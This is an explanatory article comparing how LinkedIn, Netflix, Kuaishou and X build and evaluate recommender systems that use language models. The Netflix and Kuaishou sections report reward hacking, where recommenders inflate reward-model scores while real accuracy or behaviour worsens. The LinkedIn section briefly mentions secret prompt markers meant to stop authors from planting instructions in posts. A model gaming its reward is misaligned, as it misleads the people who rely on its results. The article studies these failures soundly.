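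Sanjabi and Firooz don't report a test of this kind. They test 360Brew on IFEval, a public benchmark of instructions that software can verify, such as a minimum word count, but following those instructions is a different skill from weighing evidence. There is also reason to expect the weights in the prompt to fail, because training rewards the model for predicting what members did. If the percentage in the prompt changes while the recorded behaviour stays the same, the model predicts best by ignoring the percentage.

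LinkedIn's later work found that numbers in prompts can have little effect. In *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models*, Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2026) included each post's raw popularity counts in their model's prompt. The correlation between those counts and the model's scores was almost zero (−0.004). It rose to 0.116 when they added popularity as a percentage, but they also shortened the posts to 60 tokens at the same time, so the percentages may not explain the whole increase. These numbers were facts about posts, not instructions, but the result is still a reason for product designers not to assume that typing "30%" in a prompt works like setting a scoring weight.

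### The offline results and a live test

The team tested 360Brew on more than 30 prediction tasks across at least eight parts of LinkedIn. For tasks in the training data, the test data came from at least a month later. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model scores a random item the member acted on above a random item the member didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Sanjabi and Firooz report that 360Brew roughly matched or beat the production models without task-specific fine-tuning.

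Four of the tasks came from parts of LinkedIn that were absent from the training data. On these, 360Brew did about as well as, or better than, the production models LinkedIn had trained specifically for them. This is the best evidence that a prompt alone can create a useful instance. But the model had already learned from members' behaviour elsewhere on LinkedIn, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on another company's site.

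360Brew's lead over the production model was largest for members with little history. The lead widened as the team lowered the maximum number of past interactions from 100 to 5, probably because a profile is informative even about someone who has never clicked on anything. More history improved 360Brew's own predictions up to a point, but performance fell with the longest prompts, which Sanjabi attributes to the model's difficulty with long inputs.

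The team also tested the models on data from later and later dates, and 360Brew's accuracy fell less than the production models' did. This suggests that LinkedIn could retrain 360Brew less often, but it doesn't show that 360Brew would be more accurate on the live feed, where LinkedIn updates its ranker every day.

The size of these advantages is hard to judge because the paper gives no AUC for any task, no margins of error and no test-set sizes, and several plots show only performance relative to a production model or another version of 360Brew. The phrase "More details to come soon" appears six times. According to the conference page for Sanjabi and Firooz's talk, the paper's public record now carries a withdrawal notice related to licensing.

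All of these results are also offline. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ranker at LinkedIn that had promising early offline results but never beat the existing feed ranker online. It was a language model that took posts and histories as text, answered questions such as whether the member would click, and used the logit for "yes" as its prediction. The paper doesn't call it 360Brew, and gives Llama 3, Meta's open language model, as an example of its starting point.

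Hertel and colleagues give several reasons. The model often made poor use of numbers such as a post's like count. It did well on posts from strangers but poorly on posts from a member's own network, because the engineers found it hard to express the strength of a relationship in words. Representing posts as text also took hundreds of tokens per post. At 300 tokens each, a history of 100 posts would fill 30,000 tokens, while the ranker that LinkedIn eventually chose needs two tokens per post.

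This is fairly strong evidence against using a text prompt to rank LinkedIn's feed, at least with the models available then. It is weaker evidence about job suggestions, where much of the useful information is already text.

### Shrinking the model

At full size, 360Brew could not have served LinkedIn's feed even if it had been more accurate. According to Firooz, a recommender may have to answer tens of thousands of requests a second, each within about half a second. LinkedIn therefore used the large model as a teacher to train smaller ones.

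In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities as well as the recorded behaviour. A log shows only that a member did or didn't apply for a job, but the teacher may put the chance at 70%, which tells the student how clear-cut the case was. Behdin, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient AI in Practice*, apply this to a LinkedIn ranking model with more than 100 billion parameters, evidently 360Brew. The loss on each answer is:

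loss = 0.9 × (distance from the teacher's probabilities) + 0.1 × (error on the recorded action)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Students that learned only from recorded actions had an AUC 0.62% lower than the teacher's with 8 billion parameters and 1.21% lower with 3 billion. Distillation reduced the gap to less than 0.1% for the 8-billion-parameter student.

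The engineers then prune the student, removing parts of the network that contribute little, and distil again to recover lost quality. Firooz says this works best in small steps. Pruning too much at once reduced quality by up to 1%, while gradual pruning caused almost no loss. They also score up to 500 candidates in one pass. The model can use the member's history to score every candidate, but the software stops the candidates from influencing one another. Over four or five releases, these and other changes cut the response time by a factor of 7 and let each chip handle 30 times as many requests.

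Behdin and colleagues produced a model less than a twentieth of the original size, but they measured its quality on tasks that were in the training data. The appeal of 360Brew was that it could handle a new task with a new prompt. The four-task result came from the 150-billion-parameter model, and the small model may have lost some of that flexibility even if it matches the large one on familiar tasks. Anyone planning to launch a new screen with a prompt would need to repeat the unseen-task test on the small model.

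### Governing one shared model

Sanjabi and Firooz argue that a shared model makes moderation and governance easier, "ensuring simultaneous benefits across all platforms". They don't test this, but the argument has some merit. Suppose an auditor finds that LinkedIn's rankers undervalue people who have taken a career break. With 30 separate models, 30 teams may have to find and fix the problem, and some may never do so. With a shared model, one team can correct the training data once.

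But a shared model can also spread an error to every product that uses it. If 360Brew learned to undervalue members who had taken career breaks, those members could lose out in job suggestions, recruiters' searches and the feed. Separate models make different mistakes, so someone whom the job ranker ranks too low may still do well elsewhere. Similarly, a model trained without data from members in the European Union could be less accurate for them in every product that used it.

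Compression also makes corrections slower than the argument implies. If products run distilled copies, a correction to the teacher reaches members only after engineers have distilled, pruned, tested and released each copy again. Engineers need to test each task and group of members separately. Behdin and colleagues average AUC across tasks, and if AUC fell by 3 percentage points on one of 30 tasks and stayed the same on the rest, the average would fall by only 0.1 points.

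I expect a shared model to make governance easier only if LinkedIn also tests every instance after each change, records who edits the prompts, and can return one product to an earlier version without affecting the others. Otherwise, the shared model mainly makes changes faster, including bad ones.

### What LinkedIn runs in 2026

People who give advice on getting noticed on LinkedIn often say that 360Brew now runs the feed. In *A 150-Billion-Parameter Model Now Controls LinkedIn Distribution. Here Is What Changed*, adilghazali writes that the model "now controls every content decision on the platform". In *Reverse-Engineering LinkedIn's 360Brew From Their Engineering Blog*, Lecocq likewise describes a single 150-billion-parameter model that replaced the feed's ranking system in 2026, and says LinkedIn built it on Llama 3.

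LinkedIn's engineers contradict this. The 360Brew paper calls the model "pre-production", and Sanjabi said in the talk that the full-size version could not serve online. 360Brew started from Mixtral. The confusion may arise because its compressed student models and LinkedIn's feed retriever are based on Llama 3. The published accounts of the feed describe two other models, one for retrieval and one for ranking, though a compressed descendant of 360Brew may well be running somewhere on LinkedIn.

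The retriever does use a language model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that Ramanujam and colleagues fine-tuned on 5 million pairs of members and posts to find posts from outside a member's network. The model processes the member's profile and history as one text and the post as another, and the software averages each text's token vectors into an embedding. Training moves a member's embedding closer to those of posts the member engaged with and away from those of other posts. Because the two texts go through the model separately, LinkedIn can compute embeddings in advance and only has to look up the nearest posts when someone opens the app. A new post can be retrieved within about a minute. In an earlier version of the paper, Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2025) reported that computing the embeddings required 48 Nvidia H100 chips.

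The offline test measured what share of the existing ranker's highest-ranked posts also appeared in the retriever's top ten. Random choice found 7% of them, Llama 3 without fine-tuning found 24%, and the fine-tuned model found 42%. Llama's general training was therefore useful by itself, although LinkedIn's engineers, unlike YouTube's, didn't test a model that started from random parameters. The test treats the ranker's choices as correct, so a retriever would get no credit for finding good posts that the ranker had placed too low.

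In a live test, the retriever raised the number of members who engaged with the feed each day by 0.2% and revenue by 0.8%. Among members with few connections or few available posts, professional interactions rose by 1.17% and revenue by 3.29%. Posts from connections still made up most of what members saw, and the engineers were only exploring language-model embeddings for those posts.

Platform staff control this stage mainly through the training examples and through filters that remove posts that are unapproved, from blocked authors or in languages the member doesn't understand. Authors also have some influence because the text of their posts goes into the model. To discourage people from hiding instructions in that text, LinkedIn keeps secret the markers that separate the parts of its prompts.

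Hertel and colleagues built Feed SR to rank the feed after the text-prompted ranker fell short. It uses the transformer design but learns from LinkedIn's records of behaviour. Its input is up to 1,000 posts that a member has seen and what the member did with each. It predicts actions such as a long pause, a like or a comment, and LinkedIn combines the predictions using scoring weights. By 2026 it had served most of the feed's traffic for over three months. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU-powered ranking* and VentureBeat's *How LinkedIn replaced five feed retrieval systems with one LLM model* describe a "Generative Recommender" that processes over 1,000 past interactions. This is probably Feed SR under another name.

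Feed SR still uses a language model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3 with 600 million parameters, to turn each member's profile into an embedding that the ranker takes as an extra input. Adding this embedding raised AUC for predicting long pauses by more than 2% for members with fewer than ten recorded actions.

| System | Where LinkedIn tested it | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 retriever | Suggested posts in the feed | Members engaging daily +0.2%, revenue +0.8% |
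| Feed SR | Ranking of the feed | Time spent +2.10%, likes, comments and reshares +3.52% |
| PAIR | People suggestions in LinkedIn's paid Premium service | Click-through +7.5% |

Feed SR's gains were largest for the most active members, and it made no significant difference for new ones. The retriever showed roughly the opposite pattern. The two tests had different baselines and grouped members differently, but their results fit the 360Brew finding that text helps most when there is little behaviour to learn from. The table's figures all measure engagement or revenue, not whether members found the suggestions useful in their work.

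The last row comes from *PAIR* (2026), an October paper on a new retrieval model. LinkedIn tested it live only on that one Premium feature, and the paper leaves open whether it would work for job matching or email recommendations. Nearly two years after 360Brew, LinkedIn was still building and testing some recommenders separately for individual screens.

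## Netflix and Kuaishou: training toward a reward and testing the result

A model that predicts behaviour well will recommend whatever people tend to click, including films they give up on after ten minutes. Companies therefore often train the model again to favour outcomes they score highly. YouTube uses a handwritten formula to give some clicks more weight than others. Netflix uses separate models to estimate how valuable each past viewing was, and gives the most valuable ones the most weight in training. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose apps have 400 million daily users, has its recommender generate new suggestions and scores them with a reward model.

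### Netflix's two phases

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranker built from an open-source language model. In Phase 1, Netflix trains the model on company data to produce a shared backbone that encodes information about the catalogue and members' behaviour. In Phase 2, engineers train the backbone further for ranking. As with LinkedIn's 360Brew, the input is a member's history in words, but GenRec scores the full catalogue in one pass instead of considering one item at a time. It does this by condensing the prompt into a single vector and comparing that with a learned vector for each title. Because it scores only titles in the catalogue, it can't recommend films that Netflix doesn't have, as unadapted language models often do.

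Engineers write the rules that turn a viewing history into a prompt. They keep long plays and thumbs-up ratings, drop very short plays and compress binge-watching sessions. These rules shortened a typical prompt from about 5,000 tokens to 1,700 with almost no loss of accuracy, and cut serving costs to roughly a third. Phase 2 also includes some next-token training on the text histories and predicted titles, meant to preserve the general language ability that YouTube's early versions lost and to keep the model responsive to written instructions.

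Several reward models set the weight of each training example. Some estimate long-term satisfaction, giving high values to viewing that was associated in past data with members returning, exploring more of the catalogue or watching for longer over time. Others serve Netflix's business goals, such as balancing films against games and live events, or new titles against old ones, which may differ from what members want. The satisfaction estimates, like YouTube's measures, are based on behaviour and don't show separately whether members were glad they watched.

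The team measured each phase's contribution with mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the title the member chose. A title in first place scores 1, and one in fourth place scores 0.25. Using the Phase 1 backbone instead of an off-the-shelf language model raised the average by 10–20%. Phase 2 then added 35–50% over a fresh backbone, and two weeks later its advantage had grown to about 80%.

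Much of that growth probably came from the backbone becoming outdated as new titles arrived and tastes shifted. If the Phase 2 model's score stayed level, the backbone's score fell by 17% to 25% in two weeks (1.50/1.80 = 0.83 and 1.35/1.80 = 0.75). Netflix updates the backbone less often because that training is expensive, so it relies on frequent Phase 2 runs to keep recommendations current.

GenRec's offline score was 1.6% higher than that of Netflix's existing ranker. In a four-week live test on about 10% of traffic, it improved what Li and colleagues call the core online metric by 0.006%. They report that this improvement was statistically significant but don't say what the metric measures. GenRec needed about a fortieth as many labelled examples in Phase 2, although that comparison excludes what the backbone learned in Phase 1. The stronger argument for GenRec is its simplicity, because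 it matched a ranker that engineers had tuned for years, without using that ranker's thousands of handmade inputs.

### Learning only from what people watched

Netflix's log, like any other, cannot record how someone would have reacted to a Korean drama they were never shown. Researchers call these unobserved outcomes counterfactuals. Engineers can train a reward model to predict them, but the predictions may be poor.

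*Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* (Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) checked this on public data and on Netflix's own. On MovieLens 1M, a public set of film ratings from 6,040 people, the reward model had a mean squared error of 1.22, worse than the 0.92 from simply predicting each film's average rating. On Netflix data, the reward model's average error was smaller than that of any simple average, but its squared error was slightly larger than that from predicting each member's own average, which suggests that it made some bigger mistakes.

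A recommender that trains against such a model can learn to exploit its mistakes, a failure known as reward hacking. The team tried PPO, a reinforcement-learning method also used to train chatbots. On MovieLens 1M, PPO raised the reward model's average score by 16%, but the recommender's accuracy at ranking films that people had rated highly fell by 77%. The test may exaggerate the damage because, like most offline tests, it counts good suggestions as errors if they aren't in the log. On Netflix data, PPO's top-ten accuracy was only 5% below that of a simpler reward-weighted method.

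Advantage-weighted fine-tuning trains only on recorded choices and gives the better ones more weight, so it needs no reward estimates for unseen titles. Chidambaram, Xu and colleagues proposed a version for recommenders, called A-SFT, in a Netflix blog post in October 2025. The advantage is a choice's reward minus the average reward expected for that person in that situation. If someone who usually gives three stars gives a film four, its advantage is 1. Methods of this kind commonly multiply each example's training loss by exp(advantage/λ), where engineers choose the number λ.

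The 2026 paper shows that the average can be left out. When each recommendation stands alone, the best model under this scheme satisfies:

P(title) ∝ P_log(title) × exp(reward/λ)

P_log is how often people in that situation chose the title in the log. The average is the same for every title, so subtracting it scales all the weights equally and doesn't change the probabilities, which means engineers don't have to estimate the average. This holds exactly only for a model flexible enough to fit every member. In a real model, which shares its parameters among members, people who give generous ratings will have more influence.

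In this invented example, members in a given situation choose a thriller 70% of the time and give it three stars on average. They choose a drama the other 30% of the time and give it five. The last column shows how much a rating that is one star too high increases an example's weight.

| λ | Thriller | Drama | Effect of a one-star error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward weighting | 70% | 30% | None |
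| 4 | 59% | 41% | × 1.3 |
| 1 | 24% | 76% | × 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 96% | × 7.4 |

Lowering λ moves the model more strongly towards titles with high ratings, but makes it more sensitive to noise, such as a rating someone gave in a bad mood. On the public datasets, results were best with λ between about 0.5 and 1. The paper also proves a limit on how much noisy rewards can reduce the average reward, but the limit is too loose to help in practice. With 10,000 titles and 95% confidence, it allows a fall of about ten times the noise level. If ratings vary by half a star, that is five stars, more than the whole range of a five-star scale.

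Compared with plain imitation of the log, exponential weighting improved top-ten ranking by 12% on MovieLens 1M and by about 9% on two larger public datasets. Weighting by the raw reward improved it by 10% on MovieLens and 5–6% on the others. On Netflix data, the exponential version scored about twice as high as the raw one. All these tests were offline and used HSTU, a transformer that learns from behaviour alone, so they are evidence about the training method but not about its effect on a language model. GenRec also applies its rewards to engagement that has already happened, so it avoids the hardest predictions.

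### Kuaishou's single model and its reward

Kuaishou's older system passed videos through retrieval, a preliminary ranking and a final ranking, each with its own models and objectives. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes one model that replaces all three stages. It processes a person's viewing history and generates the semantic IDs of up to 512 videos, at about a tenth of the old system's operating cost. This first version of OneRec did not start from a language model, and the report lists combining OneRec with one as future work. However, a vision-language model helped describe the videos before software computed their IDs.

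OneRec first learns to imitate a log of what the older system showed people. To let it improve on that system, Kuaishou adds reinforcement learning with a reward called the P-Score. The reward model has separate branches that predict actions such as long views, likes and comments, and a final network that combines what they have learned into one number. The report presents this as a personalised replacement for the usual weighted sum, but the published formula suggests a smaller change. Training reduces the weighted total of the P-Score's errors in predicting each action, and a network that did this perfectly would output:

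P-Score = [w(like) × P(like) + w(long view) × P(long view) + …] / [w(like) + w(long view) + …]

If a like has weight 1 and a long view has weight 3, a video with a 10% chance of a like and a 50% chance of a long view scores (0.1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.4. Apart from the division by a constant, this is the old scoring formula. Engineers still choose the weights, but the weights now take effect through the reward model's training, where outsiders would have more trouble finding them.

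For a sample of 1% of users, OneRec generates a batch of videos and the reward model scores each one. Each video's advantage is its score minus the batch's average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. Four videos with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the last video more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how much a poor video can change the model. Since most users have never seen these videos, the method depends on the reward model's guesses, and Chidambaram and colleagues found this kind of guess unreliable.

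The report describes "slight reward hacking" in an experiment that used the predicted chance of watching a video as the reward. When the model learned from its own latest suggestions instead of those of an earlier version, the predicted chance rose by 5.6%, but the gain in time spent in the app over the old system rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. In both cases, people viewed about 14% fewer videos than under the old system.

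Reinforcement learning also made more than half of the IDs that OneRec generated invalid, meaning that they matched no video. Engineers added a reward for valid IDs and at first applied it to the model's five most probable suggestions out of 128. Those five soon became valid every time, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. Rewarding five random suggestions instead brought overall validity to 95%.

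Staff can also enforce policy through the reward. Without filters, OneRec showed many more clips from content farms, accounts that mostly repost and re-edit other people's videos. Kuaishou lowered the P-Score of such clips whenever their share passed a set limit, which cut their exposure by 9.59% while watch time stayed steady. Staff have to notice each such problem and write a rule for it.

### What happened on live users

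Kuaishou compared two versions of OneRec with its old system for a week on 5% of traffic. In one, OneRec's own output decided what people saw. In the other, the reward model picked the best of OneRec's suggestions. These are the results in the main app:

| Change from the old system | OneRec alone | With reward-model selection |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% |
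| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% |

In Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, the single model increased time spent by 0.06% on its own and by 1.24% with a selection step added. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from that step, in which a second model does the work of a ranker. Roughly matching the old pipeline on time spent with a single model, at a tenth of the cost, is a considerable achievement, but Kuaishou needed the second model to beat the old pipeline.

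The next version, described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), relies on people's actual reactions. Software compares how long someone watched a video with how long the same person watched earlier videos of similar length. The top quarter of viewings count as +1, videos that people marked as disliked count as −1, and training ignores the rest. Real reactions avoid the errors of a reward model but exist only for videos that people have seen. By then, OneRec was serving a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, so the log included reactions to its own choices, which supplied some of the missing counterfactuals. In the main app, training on reactions to the old system's choices alone cut comments by 5.0% compared with the first OneRec, while including reactions to OneRec's choices raised them by 6.4%.

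The choice of reward also affected which behaviour increased. In another test of the new design, training with the reward model raised comments in the main app by 15.5% and time in the app by 0.27%, while training with real reactions raised comments by 0.9% and time by 0.30%. Kuaishou deployed a version that used only real reactions. Over a week, it increased time in the main app by 0.47% and time in Kuaishou Lite by 0.74%, compared with the first OneRec.

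In that trial, OneRec-V2 handled only part of the test group's requests. Kuaishou also sent it every request from a separate 1% of traffic. In the main app, comments rose by 29% but views of new videos fell by 44.7%. In Kuaishou Lite, views of new videos fell by 36.7%. Semantic IDs had helped new videos at YouTube, but they evidently weren't enough to prevent these losses at Kuaishou. Such losses could discourage creators from uploading, which a one-week test cannot measure.

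*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) addresses the conflict between goals by adding specialised generators for shares, new videos and watch time to a general one. In live use, each specialist's suggestions performed best on its own goal. The three specialists add about 20% more parameters, and running all four generators takes 2.23 times as much computation as running one. Staff could presumably adjust the feed by changing how many candidates each generator supplies.

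### A public benchmark for private systems

Outside researchers cannot repeat these live tests, but they can examine the models and data that Kuaishou released with *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025). The models have 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters and start from Alibaba's language model Qwen3. The release includes RecIF-Bench, a benchmark that covers about 120 million interactions between 200,000 Kuaishou users and short videos, advertisements and products. The benchmark tests models on a random fifth of these users, whom the team kept out of training.

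| What RecIF-Bench tests | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Understanding an item's ID | Describe the item in words |
| Basic recommendation | Predict the next video, advertisement or product; predict whether someone will engage with a given video |
| Following instructions | Recommend items for a written request; predict items that will get a particular action, such as a share |
| Reasoning | Explain why an item suits a person |

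In 21% of cases, the best model's 32 short-video suggestions included something the person later engaged with, compared with about 10% for standard recommenders. The written-request task is especially relevant to steerable feeds because, unlike YouTube's click logs, it includes examples in which someone's words change the right answer. The model's 32 suggestions included 35% of the items that people engaged with after a request, compared with 24% for an earlier method using a language model of similar size. Another language model grades the explanations using reference answers that Gemini wrote, so those scores don't show whether users would find the explanations true or useful.

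Again, learning to recommend damaged other skills. The best model scored 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 72% for the original Qwen3. On IFEval, the test of following instructions that LinkedIn also used, it scored 76%, down from 86%. The IFEval score had fallen to 62% after the first round of fine-tuning. The final loss would have been larger without a later stage in which the original Qwen3 graded the new model's answers to general questions.

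The final stage is reinforcement learning with a much simpler reward than the P-Score. The reward is 1 if the generated answer contains the item in the log and 0 otherwise. A video that the person would have liked more but never saw adds nothing to the reward. This trains the model to do well on the benchmark's own measure, so a higher benchmark score afterwards is weak evidence of better recommendations.

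### Memorised answers and live feeds

Another problem with public datasets such as MovieLens and Amazon's product reviews is that they have been online for years, so a base model's original training may have included them. The model could then recall a person's next rating instead of predicting it from their tastes. Suppose it has memorised 10% of the test answers and correctly predicts 20% of the rest. Its score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%, compared with the 20% it would achieve on a new site.

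Researchers can give the model the start of a person's record from the public file and check whether it reproduces the following lines exactly, including details that nobody could infer from taste. They can also repeat the recommendation test on data recorded after the model's training ended. If the model does much worse on the newer data, it may have been relying on memory, though changing tastes could also explain the drop.

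The released OneRec models beat the next-best method by an average of 26.8% on ten Amazon datasets. The team removed text resembling its test sets from the general material added during training, but this couldn't undo any exposure to that text in Qwen3's earlier training. Some of the compared methods don't use a language model, so they had no such exposure. The Amazon result is therefore weaker evidence of general skill than the same margin on unpublished data would be. RecIF-Bench is safer for now because its logs are newer, but future base models may be trained on them.

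Even if a model is tested only on new people, its training data may include other users' behaviour from the test period. The model can then learn which videos were about to become popular, information that a live recommender would not have. The OneRec-V2 report warns that training on whole user histories can cause this kind of leak.

A public score is still useful for screening. If a method does no better than a simple baseline on RecIF-Bench, it probably isn't worth testing live, and a large gap between two methods trained on the same data suggests that one has learned more about behaviour. But the score doesn't predict how much a live feed will improve. GenRec gained 1.6% offline but only 0.006% online, and LinkedIn's text-prompted feed ranker looked promising offline but never beat the existing one. A fixed log also doesn't capture how a recommender changes the supply of videos and who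 gets seen. A RecIF-Bench score would not have shown the 45% fall in views of new videos that Kuaishou found when OneRec-V2 handled all of a group's requests.

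## X: a ranking system with published code

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind For You, the default feed in its app. Kuaishou has released models and data that outsiders can test, but not its feed software. Twitter first published ranking code in March 2023, and X updated it in 2025. In January 2026 X published a redesigned system, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The next two major releases came in May and August.

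| Release | Main additions | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2026 | Sample code for retrieval and ranking | Scoring weights, any trained model |
| 15 May 2026 | A small trained model, code for services that label posts | Scoring weights |
| 13 August 2026 | Scoring weights, training code, synthetic training data, visibility filters | Live model parameters, classifier prompts, some rules |

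In January, X withheld the scoring weights "for security reasons", Engadget reported in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X added them in August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab. The same release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

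### From a history to predictions

When a user opens the feed, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, X's main recommendation model, supplies posts from other accounts. Its retriever, like LinkedIn's, picks the posts whose embeddings are closest to the user's. Phoenix's ranker then scores the posts from both sources.

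The ranker's input lists the posts the person has responded to, each with its author, the response and the part of the app where the response happened, followed by the candidate posts. Like older recommenders, Phoenix represents posts, authors and users as rows in embedding tables. To keep the tables manageable, it finds each row by hashing, a fixed calculation that turns an ID into a row number. Two posts can get the same row number, so Phoenix hashes each ID in several ways, and posts that share one row will rarely share all of them. The input doesn't include the words of a post, so the ranker learns from who responded to what.

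The ranker makes about 60 predictions for each candidate post, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code. Most are probabilities that the user will take a particular action, such as liking the post, replying to it, copying its link or muting its author. Others are quantities, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

As at LinkedIn, the model scores many candidates together, but a mask keeps each one's score from depending on the others. Without the mask, a cat video might get a predicted 10% chance of a like in a batch of dull posts and 6% in a batch full of better cat videos. With it, the prediction is the same in any batch, so X can save and reuse it. JOPR found that X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes. If the user refreshes the feed in that time and at least 500 are available, X skips the usual retrieval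 and scoring. But the ranker can't account for ten candidates being about the same football match, so later steps have to add variety.

### Where Grok comes in

According to X's notes, engineers gave Grok-1's transformer code new input embeddings and the mask, and trained the resulting network to predict engagement. Some coverage goes further and gives the impression that Grok, xAI's chatbot, reads every post and decides who should see it. Engadget, for example, describes the ranker as "a Grok-like large language model". In its January notes, X (2026) describes the sample code as representative of the internal model, apart from "specific scaling optimizations".

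These notes don't show that the ranker started from Grok's trained parameters, and knowledge of language would help little in processing hashed IDs. The published evidence therefore doesn't show that Phoenix is a fine-tuned chatbot. X would also need another component to let users adjust the feed in words, as it has promised.

A separate service called Grox uses language models to label posts. According to xAI, Grox's tasks include detecting spam, sorting posts into categories and enforcing X's rules. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that Grox also processes images and transcribes speech in videos.

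Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) describes how one Grox classifier handles coordinated spam in replies. The software sends a thread to a language model, which returns a list of suspected spam. Fixed rules then discard the list if the newest reply isn't on it, if it contains only one reply, or if the author of the original post has already answered the suspected account. Otherwise, the software sets the detected reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a label that can limit its visibility.

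Some replies never reach the classifier. X exempts threads under posts by people with fewer than 1,000 followers, accounts with a high internal reputation score, and accounts with the grey badge that X gives to governments and international bodies. Onyx Digital Intelligence could find these policy choices because they are in the code.

The published code leaves out the prompt that tells the model what counts as spam, according to a comment, to reduce "gameability". The concern is reasonable, since a spammer could use the prompt to write replies that get through. But the prompt is also the closest thing to a written rule on coordinated spam, and people whose replies drop out of sight can't read it.

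It isn't certain that Grok does this job. The classifier code mentions Gemma, a family of open models from Google, and Onyx Digital Intelligence could not tell which model X runs. The link to Grok is clearer in the 2025 code, where *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found a component that attaches Grok's annotations to each post.

### From predictions to a score

X combines the predictions in a weighted sum, as Facebook did. These are some of the August scoring weights that Antipov lists:

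| Predicted action | Scoring weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The next table shows how the score is calculated for two invented posts, counting only likes, replies and reports. Post A has a probability of 0.10 for a like, 0.01 for a reply and 0.0001 for a report. Post B's probabilities are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.0005. The last column doubles B's report probability to 0.001.

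| | Post A | Post B | Post B, reports twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 | 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 × 0.01 = 0.050 | 5 × 0.04 = 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Report | −234 × 0.0001 = −0.023 | −234 × 0.0005 = −0.117 | −0.234 |
| Score | 0.077 | 0.103 | −0.014 |

B starts ahead because a reply counts ten times as much as a like. Doubling B's report probability takes its total below zero. X's code then maps negative totals to a narrow band just above zero, which keeps those posts behind all the others while preserving their order. B would already fall behind A at a report probability of about 0.0006. The order of the feed can therefore depend on how accurately Phoenix predicts reports, which happen a few times in 10,000 views.

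The weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will take an action, and the number of likes or reports a post already has doesn't enter the formula. After the August release, people misread the weights and claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes, because 234/0.5 = 468. X added a warning to the code the next day. According to X's explanation, as Antipov summarises it, the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so reports would hardly affect the score without a large weight. In post A, where the probability of a report is exactly a thousand times lower, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

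The weights therefore reflect both how much X values an action and how rare the action is. Outsiders would need each action's average rate to separate the two, which is a reason not to read the table as a list of X's priorities.

X also says that a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it, and that it counts toward ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. So a group that opens a post from a shared link and reports it together should have little direct effect on its ranking. JOPR adds that mass reporting could still affect moderation or the model's later training, neither of which the formula covers.

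Viewing time can also add to a post's score. Each predicted second has a weight of 0.004, so ten seconds would add 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like, unless X rescales the prediction first.

### Rules applied after the sum

Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, and so do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. If the viewer didn't follow post B's author, B's score would fall from 0.103 to 0.077, barely ahead of A. Original posts by people who follow the viewer back can get a reply weight of 20 instead of 5. If A were one of those, it would score 0.227 and rank well above B.

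Other rules spread attention among more authors. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones approach a floor of 25%. X can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place. Software then chooses a varied set of high-scoring posts from roughly the top 150. The program that inserts advertisements may reorder the posts again to keep them away from unsuitable content.

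xAI describes the system as having eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The first part may be true of what goes into the ranker. But people chose the scoring weights and all the numbers in these later rules.

### Labels and Under the Hood

A separate filter decides whether a post may appear. X selects 50 posts and shows 35, because the filter may remove some. The filter is stricter when the viewer doesn't follow the author, and JOPR counts 26 checks that apply only in that case. One of the labels the filter uses comes from a spam detector that X has tuned to miss as little spam as possible, which produces more false alarms. X doesn't recommend a post with that label to people who don't follow its author, but followers can still see it. The author may still get the usual likes from regular readers and never learn why new readers have stopped arriving.

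Users call this shadowbanning. In August X began testing Under the Hood, a tool that lets people download a summary of the labels on their own account and posts. X wants users to be able to check without its help whether it is holding their posts back, according to a company statement quoted in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). The test covers a sample of accounts that are at least a year old and posted at least ten times in the previous month.

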